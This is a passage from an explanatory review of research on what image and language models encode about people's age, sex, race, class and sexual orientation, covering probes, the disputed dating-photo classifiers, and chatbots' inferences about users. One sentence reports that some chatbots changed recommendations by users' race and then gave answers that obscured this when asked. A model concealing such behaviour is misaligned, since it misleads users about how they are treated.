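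Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays with their reports, on the same 480 X-rays they had shown to the radiologists. A linear probe on the frozen model reached 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. Yang and colleagues describe this as encoding beyond human levels. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the comparison is little evidence of what radiologists could learn to see.

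In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero and five similar models with three types of probe, all using embeddings of X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR test set. The first was linear, and the second, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), predicts each patient's group from the patients with the most similar embeddings. The third was a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer.

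| Model | Sex: linear | Sex: k-NN | Sex: MLP | Race: linear | Race: k-NN | Race: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

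A researcher who used only k-NN might conclude that almost none of these models encode race. With a linear probe, she would conclude that CXR-CLIP does and BioViL does not, and with an MLP, that all six do. The k-NN scores are low because two patients' embeddings can be similar for many reasons, such as disease or posture, and race seems to have little effect on which embeddings are close together.

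The gaps between linear and MLP probes are harder to interpret. MedCLIP may encode sex in a way that no weighted sum can recover, or the linear probe may have fitted the data poorly. Results for CheXzero give some reason to suspect a poor fit. Sourget and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.75 for sex, while Yang and colleagues' had 0.92, although both teams used MIMIC-CXR. They used different samples and may have taken the embeddings from slightly different points in the model, which could also explain the difference. Askari and Golnari also tried both types of probe, and their results for race in RAD-DINO were almost identical, at 0.802 and 0.804.

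Sourget and colleagues also made PCA plots and saw no clear pattern for sex, race or age, even in MedImageInsight, where a linear probe predicted sex with a score of 0.98. The average embeddings of men and women differed slightly in many dimensions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain how a property can be easy to predict yet account for little of a representation's variation.

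Suppose a representation varies mainly along two directions, each with a variance of 100. Along a third direction, women score about +1 and men about −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each sex. Sex accounts for about 0.5% of the total variance, and a plot of the first two directions shows no sign of it, but a linear probe can separate women from men almost perfectly along the third. The plots by Glocker and colleagues covered only the first four directions, so an attribute encoded along a later direction might not appear in them.

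### Faces and general vision models

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the original CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2021. Each neuron produces one activation. The researchers looked for the images that activated a neuron most strongly and worked out what those images had in common, rather than training a probe on labelled people.

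Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same person or character in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. The first they found responds to Spider-Man. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to Mike Pence, his vice president at the time. They also found neurons closely related to protected characteristics, including age, gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. One neuron responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, an association that had already caused offence in photo-tagging software.

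These neurons are evidence that CLIP formed units related to such attributes without being trained to classify people. But a neuron that responds to many images of older people may also respond to other things, and its activity alone does not show how much it affects the model's output. A model can also encode an attribute without a dedicated neuron, as the example of Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan showed.

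*Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) measured how well gender and age can be predicted from CLIP embeddings of face photographs. It used FairFace, a dataset designed to balance gender, race and age groups. The labels describe how a person appears to others. A logistic regression on the embeddings predicted gender correctly 96.16% of the time and age group 60.13% of the time.

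CLIP can also classify a face without a probe. A researcher compares the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of two phrases, "the face of a man" and "the face of a woman", and picks the closer phrase. This method identified gender correctly 95.06% of the time, almost as often as the probe. For age groups, it was correct only 39.84% of the time, so the embeddings contain considerably more information about age than the method extracts.

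*Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result on 11,299 smartphone photographs from the Adience collection. CLIP-based classifiers identified gender with 95.87% accuracy from the whole face and 86.17% from the area around the eyes. Image embeddings alone gave competitive results, so a developer with labelled examples can discard the part of CLIP that processes text.

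Whether this encoding is incidental is debatable. CLIP was not trained to predict gender labels, but captions often contain words such as "man" and "woman", so distinguishing men from women helps it match captions to images. Models trained only on images are a cleaner test. Kutluozen and colleagues examined one of these, DINOv3, alongside CLIP on celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. They measured how much of the variation in each model's representation could be explained by the labelled properties of the faces, and how well a probe could predict those properties. Both models had more structure related to the labels than a random network would, but the labelled properties were far from dominating the representation.

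## What is the evidence on sexual orientation?

Sexual orientation is harder to study than age or sex because few datasets record it. Most of the evidence from images comes from one experiment and two attempts to repeat it, which relied mainly on photographs people had posted on dating sites.

### A face-recognition network and a logistic regression

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported that an algorithm could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. The algorithm was a linear probe on VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. Without retraining the network, they extracted the 4,096 numbers it computes for each face, compressed these to 500 with a method similar to PCA, and fitted one logistic regression for men and one for women.

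KQED reported that the team started with 130,741 public photographs from a US dating site and kept 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people. Everyone in the sample was white, and half were gay. The team labeled each person's sexual orientation based on the gender of the partners they were looking for.

With one photograph per person, the classifier's AUROC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same kind of pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, although only the classifier had been trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same site.

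### Accurate on pairs, unreliable in a population

The AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks pairs of one gay and one straight man. In the general population, though, most men are straight, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the chance that someone whom a classifier labels as gay really is gay:

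P(gay | labelled gay) = pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)]

Here p is the proportion of people who are gay, α is the proportion of gay people the classifier labels correctly, and β is the same for straight people. In the example, p is 4% and both α and β are 90%. Among 1,000 people, the classifier correctly labels 36 of the 40 gay people but also labels 96 of the 960 straight people as gay. Of the 132 people labelled gay, 36 are gay, or 27%. For that share to exceed half, even a classifier that found every gay person would have to label roughly 96% of straight people correctly.

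With a single photograph of each man, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.81. This corresponds to getting about 73% of each group right if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, it would label 51 gay men and 251 straight men as gay, so about five out of six of those labels would be wrong.

In notes on their article, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that a user can choose a stricter cut-off. They take the same 1,000 men and an AUROC of 0.91, roughly what they achieved with five photographs. The 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men, compared with seven in a random hundred, and nine of the top ten would be gay. The classifier could therefore help someone draw up a list of likely gay men if they did not care about wrongly including straight men, even though it could not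 determine most individuals' orientation.

### What the classifier may have picked up

Wang and Kosinski noticed that the faces their classifier scored as most likely to belong to gay men had, on average, narrower jaws, longer noses and less facial hair. They linked this to the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to male hormones before birth and predicts that gay people's faces will be less typical of their gender.

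Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell made the main critique in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They suspected that the classifier was responding to how people present themselves, so they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight men and women, and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee. But same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, which suggests that the difference among younger men has more to do with fashion than hormones.

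Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed women about their appearance and habits. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a classifier using only their answers about eyeshadow would tell which was which 63% of the time, with a coin toss when the answers matched. Adding six more questions, about make-up, hair length, lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, would raise this to about 70%, close to the 71% Wang and Kosinski reported for one photograph. Height alone gave 51%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the photograph classifier was more accurate. Their survey shows that these differences exist, but not that the photograph classifier relied on them.

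Camera angle could also explain the apparent differences in face shape. A camera held below the face makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above. If so, their faces would seem to differ in shape from those of gay people even if their bone structure were the same.

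Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face should rely mainly on fixed features because it learned to recognise the same person across different photographs. That is reasonable, but the network's representation still contains a good deal of information about features that change. In tests by the researcher Tom White, which the critics cite, a classifier using VGG-Face's output distinguished happy from neutral expressions correctly 92% of the time and identified faces turned to the right without error in 576 images.

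The authors also cite an AUROC above 0.70 for men from the outline of the face alone, but the camera angle can change the outline too. They report similar accuracy on Facebook photographs, although Gelman and colleagues describe it as lower. The roughly 900 men in that test had each liked at least two pages such as "Gay and fabulous", so they were making little effort to hide their orientation.

Kosinski and Wang's best reply is that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming and style, rather than biology, reveal people's sexual orientation, because many such choices are unconscious and hard to change.

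The authors became more cautious about the hormone theory. The Conversation quotes an early version of the article as claiming "strong support" for it, whereas the later notes describe the findings as consistent with the theory but not proof of it. Yet the same notes treat this agreement as perhaps the most important sign that the classifier responds to faces and not to something else, an argument that depends on the theory being correct. In a 2021 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Kosinski said that facial images contain many nonbiological factors, including self-presentation, image quality and head position.

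The study's labels are also a problem, because they exclude bisexual people and sort everyone else into two groups. In the critics' survey, about 6% of people identified as homosexual, gay or lesbian, but 10% of men and 20% of women reported some attraction to their own sex. A classifier trained on people who openly seek same-sex partners may do worse on other people attracted to their own sex, including those who keep their orientation private and have the most to lose from exposure.

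Two gay rights groups, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the research "junk science". Critics also feared that publishing it would encourage governments to try the method. The authors answered that Stanford's ethics board had approved the study, that they had used only widely available tools, and that people deserved a warning.

### Two replications

In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. He did not ask them for permission to use their pictures, and told The Register (2019) that asking was not feasible for such a study.

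Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study, used 31,762 photographs of white users of a US dating site in his dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). The journal that published the original study also published his replication, as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

| Study | Information given to the classifier | AUROC, men | AUROC, women |
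|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | VGG-Face features, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner | VGG-Face features, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | Distances between points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner | Photograph blurred to 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang | VGG-Face features, averaged over each person's photographs | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang | Twelve attributes such as smiling, glasses and head angle | 0.55 | 0.61 |

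Both replications confirm that the classifier does better than chance on dating photographs, but neither came close to the original's 0.81 for men. In Leuner's data, women were easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result. The outline of the face was among the worst predictors in his study, though it had been one of the best in the original.

In his most revealing test, he blurred each photograph by shrinking it to five by five pixels, then fitted a logistic regression directly to the colours, without a neural network. No nose or jaw is recognisable at that size, but the classifier still achieved roughly three quarters of the network's gain over chance. Most of that gain can therefore be matched without facial detail, although VGG-Face may have relied on other information.

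Part of Leuner's signal may come from the websites. All of his photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people he downloaded came from two sites for gay users only. If the sites compress or process pictures differently, a classifier can learn to recognise the site. Leuner mentions compression as a possible explanation for the blurring result.

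Dawei Wang avoided this problem by using photographs from a single site. Gay men's faces were still brighter than straight men's, as in the original study, where Yilun Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might darken the skin. But the backgrounds of gay men's photographs were brighter by a similar amount, so the difference probably came from the lighting or editing of the whole picture. His classifier also stayed above chance when he covered 97% of each image, leaving only a thin border, and when he blurred the whole image to a single colour. With thousands of people in the sample, however, even a weak result can be statistically above chance.

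Other tests count against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. When Leuner balanced the men so that half of each group had facial hair, the AUROC barely changed, and the same was true for glasses. He found only weak correlations with head angle, though he had already discarded the photographs with the most extreme angles. He also tested pairs of portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had changed their own glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle. His classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label, but the test included only three people, photographed in similar light and clothing.

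No single cue explains the results, and the twelve attributes that Dawei Wang measured account for only part of them. He concludes that researchers cannot determine from dating photographs how much face shape contributes, and recommends using standardised laboratory photographs instead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges did no better than chance on photographs taken under controlled conditions. This suggests that people rely mostly on how someone is presented in a photograph, though a classifier might find other cues.

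Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had posted online. After shuffling the data and repeating the published selection procedure, the analysts obtained AUROCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked their work, and the posted files contained noise added to protect participants. An error that separated faces from their labels during shuffling would also push scores towards 0.5. The two replications used their own photographs, so they do not depend on these files, but the unresolved discrepancy is another reason to be cautious about the 0.81 for men.

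### Sexual orientation in text

In 2024, researchers tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, could infer sexual orientation from dating profiles. They gave it essays that OKCupid users had written for their profiles in 2012, about 300 words per person, and asked whether the author was straight, bisexual or gay. They also asked about gender, education, ethnicity and age (30 and under, or older). Most runs used 300 profiles.

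The team recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer and calculated a Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. If the essay's author is straight and the model gives probabilities of 0.7 for straight, 0.2 for bisexual and 0.1 for gay, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a wrong one made with complete confidence. The baseline is calculated only from how common each answer is.

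| Attribute | Accuracy: GPT-3.5 | Accuracy: baseline | Brier score: GPT-3.5 | Brier score: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50.4% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60.2% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Education | 79% | 55.6% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93.0% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Age | 66% | 53.2% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Orientation was the only attribute for which the model did worse than the baseline on both measures. It misclassified many straight people as gay or bisexual, the same base-rate problem that affects the photograph classifiers. The researchers removed profiles with words that revealed the writer's gender but did not do the same for orientation, so some writers may have stated theirs outright.

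When the team adjusted the model's probabilities to match how often its answers were right, the Brier score for orientation improved to 0.18. It is unclear whether that beats the baseline, because the two baseline figures are inconsistent. If 93% of the 300 profile authors were straight, a baseline that predicted those proportions would score about 0.13, not 0.29. Only about 21 authors would be gay or bisexual, which is too few for a precise estimate.

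This experiment measured the model's answers to questions, and its activations could contain more information. Little work from 2025 or 2026 has probed language models' activations for sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues' probes, for example, did not cover it. Goh and colleagues found neurons related to sexual orientation in the image model CLIP, but their method does not measure how accurately the model separates gay from straight people.

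The evidence that models encode sexual orientation is much weaker than the evidence that they encode age or sex. Probes have recovered sex from many models, often with AUROCs above 0.9 and with labels from medical records. The studies that predicted orientation from photographs tested the representation of only one network, VGG-Face, and nearly all their pictures came from dating sites. None of these experiments tested whether a model uses the information for its original task.

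## What do language models encode about the people who use them?

A chatbot learns to predict text and then to write replies that people rate highly. It is not trained directly to work out who is writing, but a good reply to a child differs from a good reply to an accountant. In 2024, Chen and colleagues looked for information about the user in Llama-2-Chat 13B, and several later studies build on their method.

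### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues used role-played conversations because few collections of real ones record the user's age or income. The labels covered four age bands, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to guess the attributes from the text. *Language Models Model Us*, the 2024 write-up of the dating-profile experiment, reports that GPT-4's guesses matched the assigned label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

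The team used two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they added a prompt asking the model about the user and took the activations there. For control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. The accuracies of 94% to 98% mentioned earlier are for the reading probes, while the control probes reached 91% to 96%. The control probes' directions steer the model better, possibly because their activations come from the state in which it normally answers. Garg's challenge, that the wording alone does about as well, applies to both kinds.

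Chen and colleagues also let 19 people chat with the model while a dashboard showed its apparent guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The participants could see the guesses, so some may have changed how they wrote.

The group then extended the work to several chatbots with downloadable weights in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They used causal mediation analysis, which splits the path from the user's attribute to the reply into two links. For the first link, they varied the role-played user and measured how the probe's reading changed. They also deleted single words from the user's messages to see which ones affected the reading. For the second link, they kept the conversation the same, shifted the activations along the probe's direction,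 and measured how the reply changed.

They repeated the second step on 120 requests. Shifting the activations had the same effects as telling the model the attribute, and gradually shifting socioeconomic status gradually changed the prices of the items the model suggested. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the attribute it encodes. But it doesn't show how much of a cue's normal effect passes through this direction, because the same cue could influence the reply by other routes.

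In the extension, probes trained on role-played conversations also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments, with 89.5% accuracy. The poster that presents this result gives no baseline and does not say whether the comments mentioned the writer's gender. The team included non-binary users at first but dropped the category because the role-played conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

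*What gives you away*, a forum post, used similar probes on a smaller Llama model to test which details of a message change the probes' readings. Changing one feature at a time in 48 ordinary messages produced 520 pairs. More complex grammar raised the education reading, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Adding a phrase such as "five-star" changed the socioeconomic reading in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget phrases such as "cheapest" did so in 1 of 16. A single emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

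The changes went in only one direction because the probe was strongly biased towards "male". It gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man, compared with 0.996 for "As a dad of three" and about 0.5 for "As a mum of three". The scores before σ converts them to probabilities are 2.75, 5.5 and 0, so the two phrases shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. A commenter suggested that the male default might come from the probe, whose constant b depends on the data used to fit it. But the model also guessed "male" 78% of the time when asked directly after one neutral message, so the probe may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the difference between the probe's readings for two messages is more trustworthy than its reading for a single message.

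The post includes one test of whether a cue affects the reply through the probe's direction. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence. Adding an emoji changed the probe's reading to female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. That focus disappeared when the emoji was kept but the activations were steered back towards "male". This is a single example, but it tests the whole path from cue to reply.

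### From stated attributes to names, jobs and hobbies

In the same post, the probe scored "My husband and I" as slightly more male than "My wife and I", so it may partly respond to gendered words, regardless of whom they describe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their training prompts to avoid this confusion. In 2,500 short messages, a user states their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and also mentions someone with different attributes. One begins "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only registers the word "rich" would misclassify this user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also added 500 questions that reveal nothing about the user, and translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten other languages.

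Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted a logistic regression probe for each attribute at every layer of four models, and kept the best layer. The scores for stated attributes are unsurprising, since the user has just given the answer. In a more interesting test, they applied the same probes, without refitting them, to users who mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked.

The researchers tested the 50 most common male and female first names in US census records, and the 50 surnames most common among Black and White Americans. With the model Magistral, the AUROC was 0.989 for the gender linked to a first name and 0.984 for the race linked to a surname. They also had users mention one of 50 occupations and compared the probes' readings with US labour statistics. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

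| Model | AUROC, stated attributes | Gender reading and women's share of the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| OLMo2 1B | 0.921 | not stated | not stated |

The class readings follow wages much less closely than the gender readings follow the make-up of the workforce. The class readings also match human stereotypes less closely. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated how strongly they associated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, with each gender, race and class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that people clearly rated differently and checked whether the probe put them in the same order. For GPT-OSS, the order matched for 80.3% of pairs on gender and race and 68.3% on class, where guessing would give 50%. On class, the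 probe's ordering of clothes and music was close to chance.

OLMo's developers have published its training text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could search it for these associations. They sampled ten billion tokens, found passages mentioning each job or sport, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. This is consistent with the model having learned the associations from this text, but doesn't prove it, because the gender shares in the text also resemble those in the real workforce and in almost any other large collection of English writing.

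Adding the directions to the models' activations changed what the models guessed about the user. Moving along the race direction shifted the guessed origin of the user's parents between France and Nigeria. The gender direction shifted the guessed first name between Max and Luna, and the class direction shifted the guessed home between Manhattan and the South Bronx. Because the models were asked for stereotypes, these results give little evidence about how the directions affect responses to ordinary requests.

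Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested career advice, which is closer to normal use. They gave GPT-OSS and GPT-5, then a leading commercial model from OpenAI, 200 pairs of jobs and asked them to choose between the stereotypically male job and the stereotypically female one. In one version, the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman". In the other, the user didn't state a gender, but the system prompt (background instructions that the user doesn't normally see) mentioned a sport the user played, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation.

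When a request stated a gender, GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context, but it answered when it had only the sport. With a male-associated sport, it recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. The article reports a figure of 62.5% for female-associated sports but describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of stereotypically male jobs, which would mean the sport shifted the advice by about 20 points. A figure caption and the methods section suggest that it is the share of advice matching the stereotype, which would mean GPT-5 recommended the male job only 37.5% of the time, a shift of about 45 points.

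The advice depended on the sport, but whether it depended on gender is less certain. A person's sport is also evidence of what they enjoy, which is a fair basis for career advice, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not probe GPT-5's activations to see what it had inferred. Their test with first names separates gender from interests better, because a name isn't direct evidence of what someone enjoys. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and powerlifting and some martial arts more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

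Users are unlikely to learn of such effects from the chatbot. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), several popular chatbots changed their recommendations when users revealed their race, but gave answers that obscured this when users asked. Correcting a chatbot's inferences may not be enough to change them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that inferences from stereotyped topics persisted for some groups even when users said they belonged to a different group.

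### Real conversations

Nearly all the users in these experiments were invented, but *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

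Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes beat both random guessing and the majority baseline only in some of the later layers, and Gemma's never did for education in one of the collections. Success was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The best scores, averaged so that each group counts equally, were about 0.4 with all groups included and about 0.7 on balanced data from two groups. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

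They also asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to choose each user's group after reading a PRISM conversation. For this test, they calculated F1 over all users pooled together, which equals accuracy when every user gets exactly one label.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
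| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common group, on two of seven attributes. That baseline is hard to beat when one group is large, as it was for sexual orientation in the dating profiles. Kimi beat random guessing on every attribute except education, but it named common groups such as "Male" and "18-34 years old" too often. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computation, so these figures may understate what it could infer.

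Even if models infer so little about real users, they may treat groups differently for other reasons. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job, and compared the answers across groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Between individual conversations, they differed by up to $20,000.

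The topic of the conversation explained more of this variation than the user's attributes did. Talking about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and talking about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they were told to ask for slightly less. A gap between age groups can therefore arise even if the model encodes nothing about age beyond the topic. But when the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the users' attributes typically fell by only about 15%.

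### Why invented users are easier to read

An assistant model playing a user is likely to give clearer cues about attributes such as age and gender than a real person would. A model told to play a 70-year-old woman has little other information about her, so the conversation tends to return to her age and gender, while a real 70-year-old woman may just ask for a pasta recipe. *Flipping the Dialogue* notes that real users phrase requests indirectly and put little effort into each message, whereas developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised text.

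Suppose a clear cue to the user's gender appears in every role-played conversation but in only one in five real ones. A probe that is right 98% of the time with the cue and 50% of the time without it will be 98% accurate on the role-played conversations, but only 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 50% = 59.6% accurate on the real ones. Its accuracy drops because most real users gave no clear cue, even though the model responds to the cue equally well in both settings.

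The design of the datasets adds to the difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's users are all either rich or poor. PRISM's groups are unequal in size, and its participants come from many countries. In the Community Alignment Dataset, about three quarters of the conversations start from a prompt that the researchers wrote, such as a request for cafés in a particular city. This removes much of the information that a person's choice of topic would normally give.

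Models may also represent stated and inferred attributes differently. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 13 attributes, including gender, income and the user's intent, on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. In three models, the probes' F1 scores were 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but fell to between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on such conversations, so the activations contained information that the first probes had missed.

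The labels for the natural conversations were the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, because nobody had recorded the users' real attributes. These probes therefore predict the model's guesses, whether or not they are right. Their results are compatible with those of Neplenbroek and colleagues, because a model can encode a consistent guess about its user that is often wrong. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the guesses over all users, the result was a European man with a middle income and no political leaning, though the models' confidence in most of these attributes was low.

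### Inference from ordinary posts

Models infer more from text in which people describe their own lives. In *Beyond Memorization*, first released in 2023, Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer personal attributes from Reddit posts and compared the answers with what human investigators could work out from the same kind of material. The best models came close to human performance, and larger models did consistently better. The comparison could not show how far a model exceeded the investigators, because there was no label to confirm a correct inference that they could not make.

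*Language Models Model Us* used people's own answers as labels instead, and found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It repeated the gender test on student essays about set topics, partly to check that GPT-3.5 had not simply seen the dating profiles in training. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 90% on the profiles. Set topics give writers less room to describe themselves, which may explain the drop. Both figures are well above Kimi's 58.6% on PRISM, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

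Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that more recent models can identify some individual authors from their writing style alone, not just the groups they belong to.

### What a race direction contains

A probe trained to predict one attribute may find a direction that combines several things. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined directions for race and ethnicity in three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes used final-layer activations, averaged over all tokens, to predict which group a text was about. One dataset contained machine-written toxic statements about minority groups, and the other contained sentences from hospital notes.

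They used the logit lens to interpret a direction. A language model ends with a matrix, W, that converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying W by the probe's direction for a group also gives a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens indicate what the direction represents.

Many of these tokens were names for the group, such as "Asian" or "indigenous". Others were places, such as Mexico, Colombia and Chile for Mistral's Latino direction. Hu and colleagues then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction. One Llama neuron aligned with the Asian direction had Chinese surnames among its top tokens, including Li, Huang and Wang. Neurons aligned with the Native American direction were associated with colonisation, and some aligned with the Black direction were associated with slavery, segregation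 or racial slurs.

The researchers kept only neurons whose tokens clearly matched the group, which guaranteed some match but did not determine whether the tokens would be surnames, countries or stereotypes. The neurons were also less specific than their tokens suggest. Those for Latino people responded most strongly to text about Latino people in two of the models, but those for Asian and Native American people often showed little preference for text about those groups.

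The hospital notes show how much a direction depends on the data used to find it. Some sentences stated a patient's race, while others only implied it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. Probes trained on the explicit sentences found general terms such as "African" and "Asian". Probes trained on the implicit ones found countries and languages, and in all three models the direction for White patients pointed to Russia, because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in these notes. A researcher who used this direction to measure whether a chatbot treats its user as White might mostly be measuring whether the conversation relates to Russia.

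Both datasets describe people in the text, who may not be the person using the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked at users directly, without choosing the attributes in advance. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions included user traits that could be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation. Some details in the descriptions are false, so the team gives more weight to themes that recur over many tokens.

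Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and one recurring theme in the descriptions helped to explain why. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, well before the reply switched to Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the theme appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. To predict those replies, the model had to infer the writer's first language from any traces left by the translation.

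## Why do models learn these attributes?

There are four main explanations for why a model encodes an attribute it was not trained to learn. The attribute may depend on the same features as the model's task. It may correlate with the label the model is learning to predict. In a language model, information about the author helps predict the next word. Finally, the probe may have detected something else that differs between groups, such as a scanner or an illness. More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

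### Shared features

Edges, textures and face shapes help a network with many tasks. Jawline shape, for example, can help to tell men from women, but it also carries some information about age. If a network trained to classify sex encodes jawline shape, a probe can use it to help predict age. Sensitive attributes should then be decodable even when they have no connection to the training label, and from networks trained for very different purposes.

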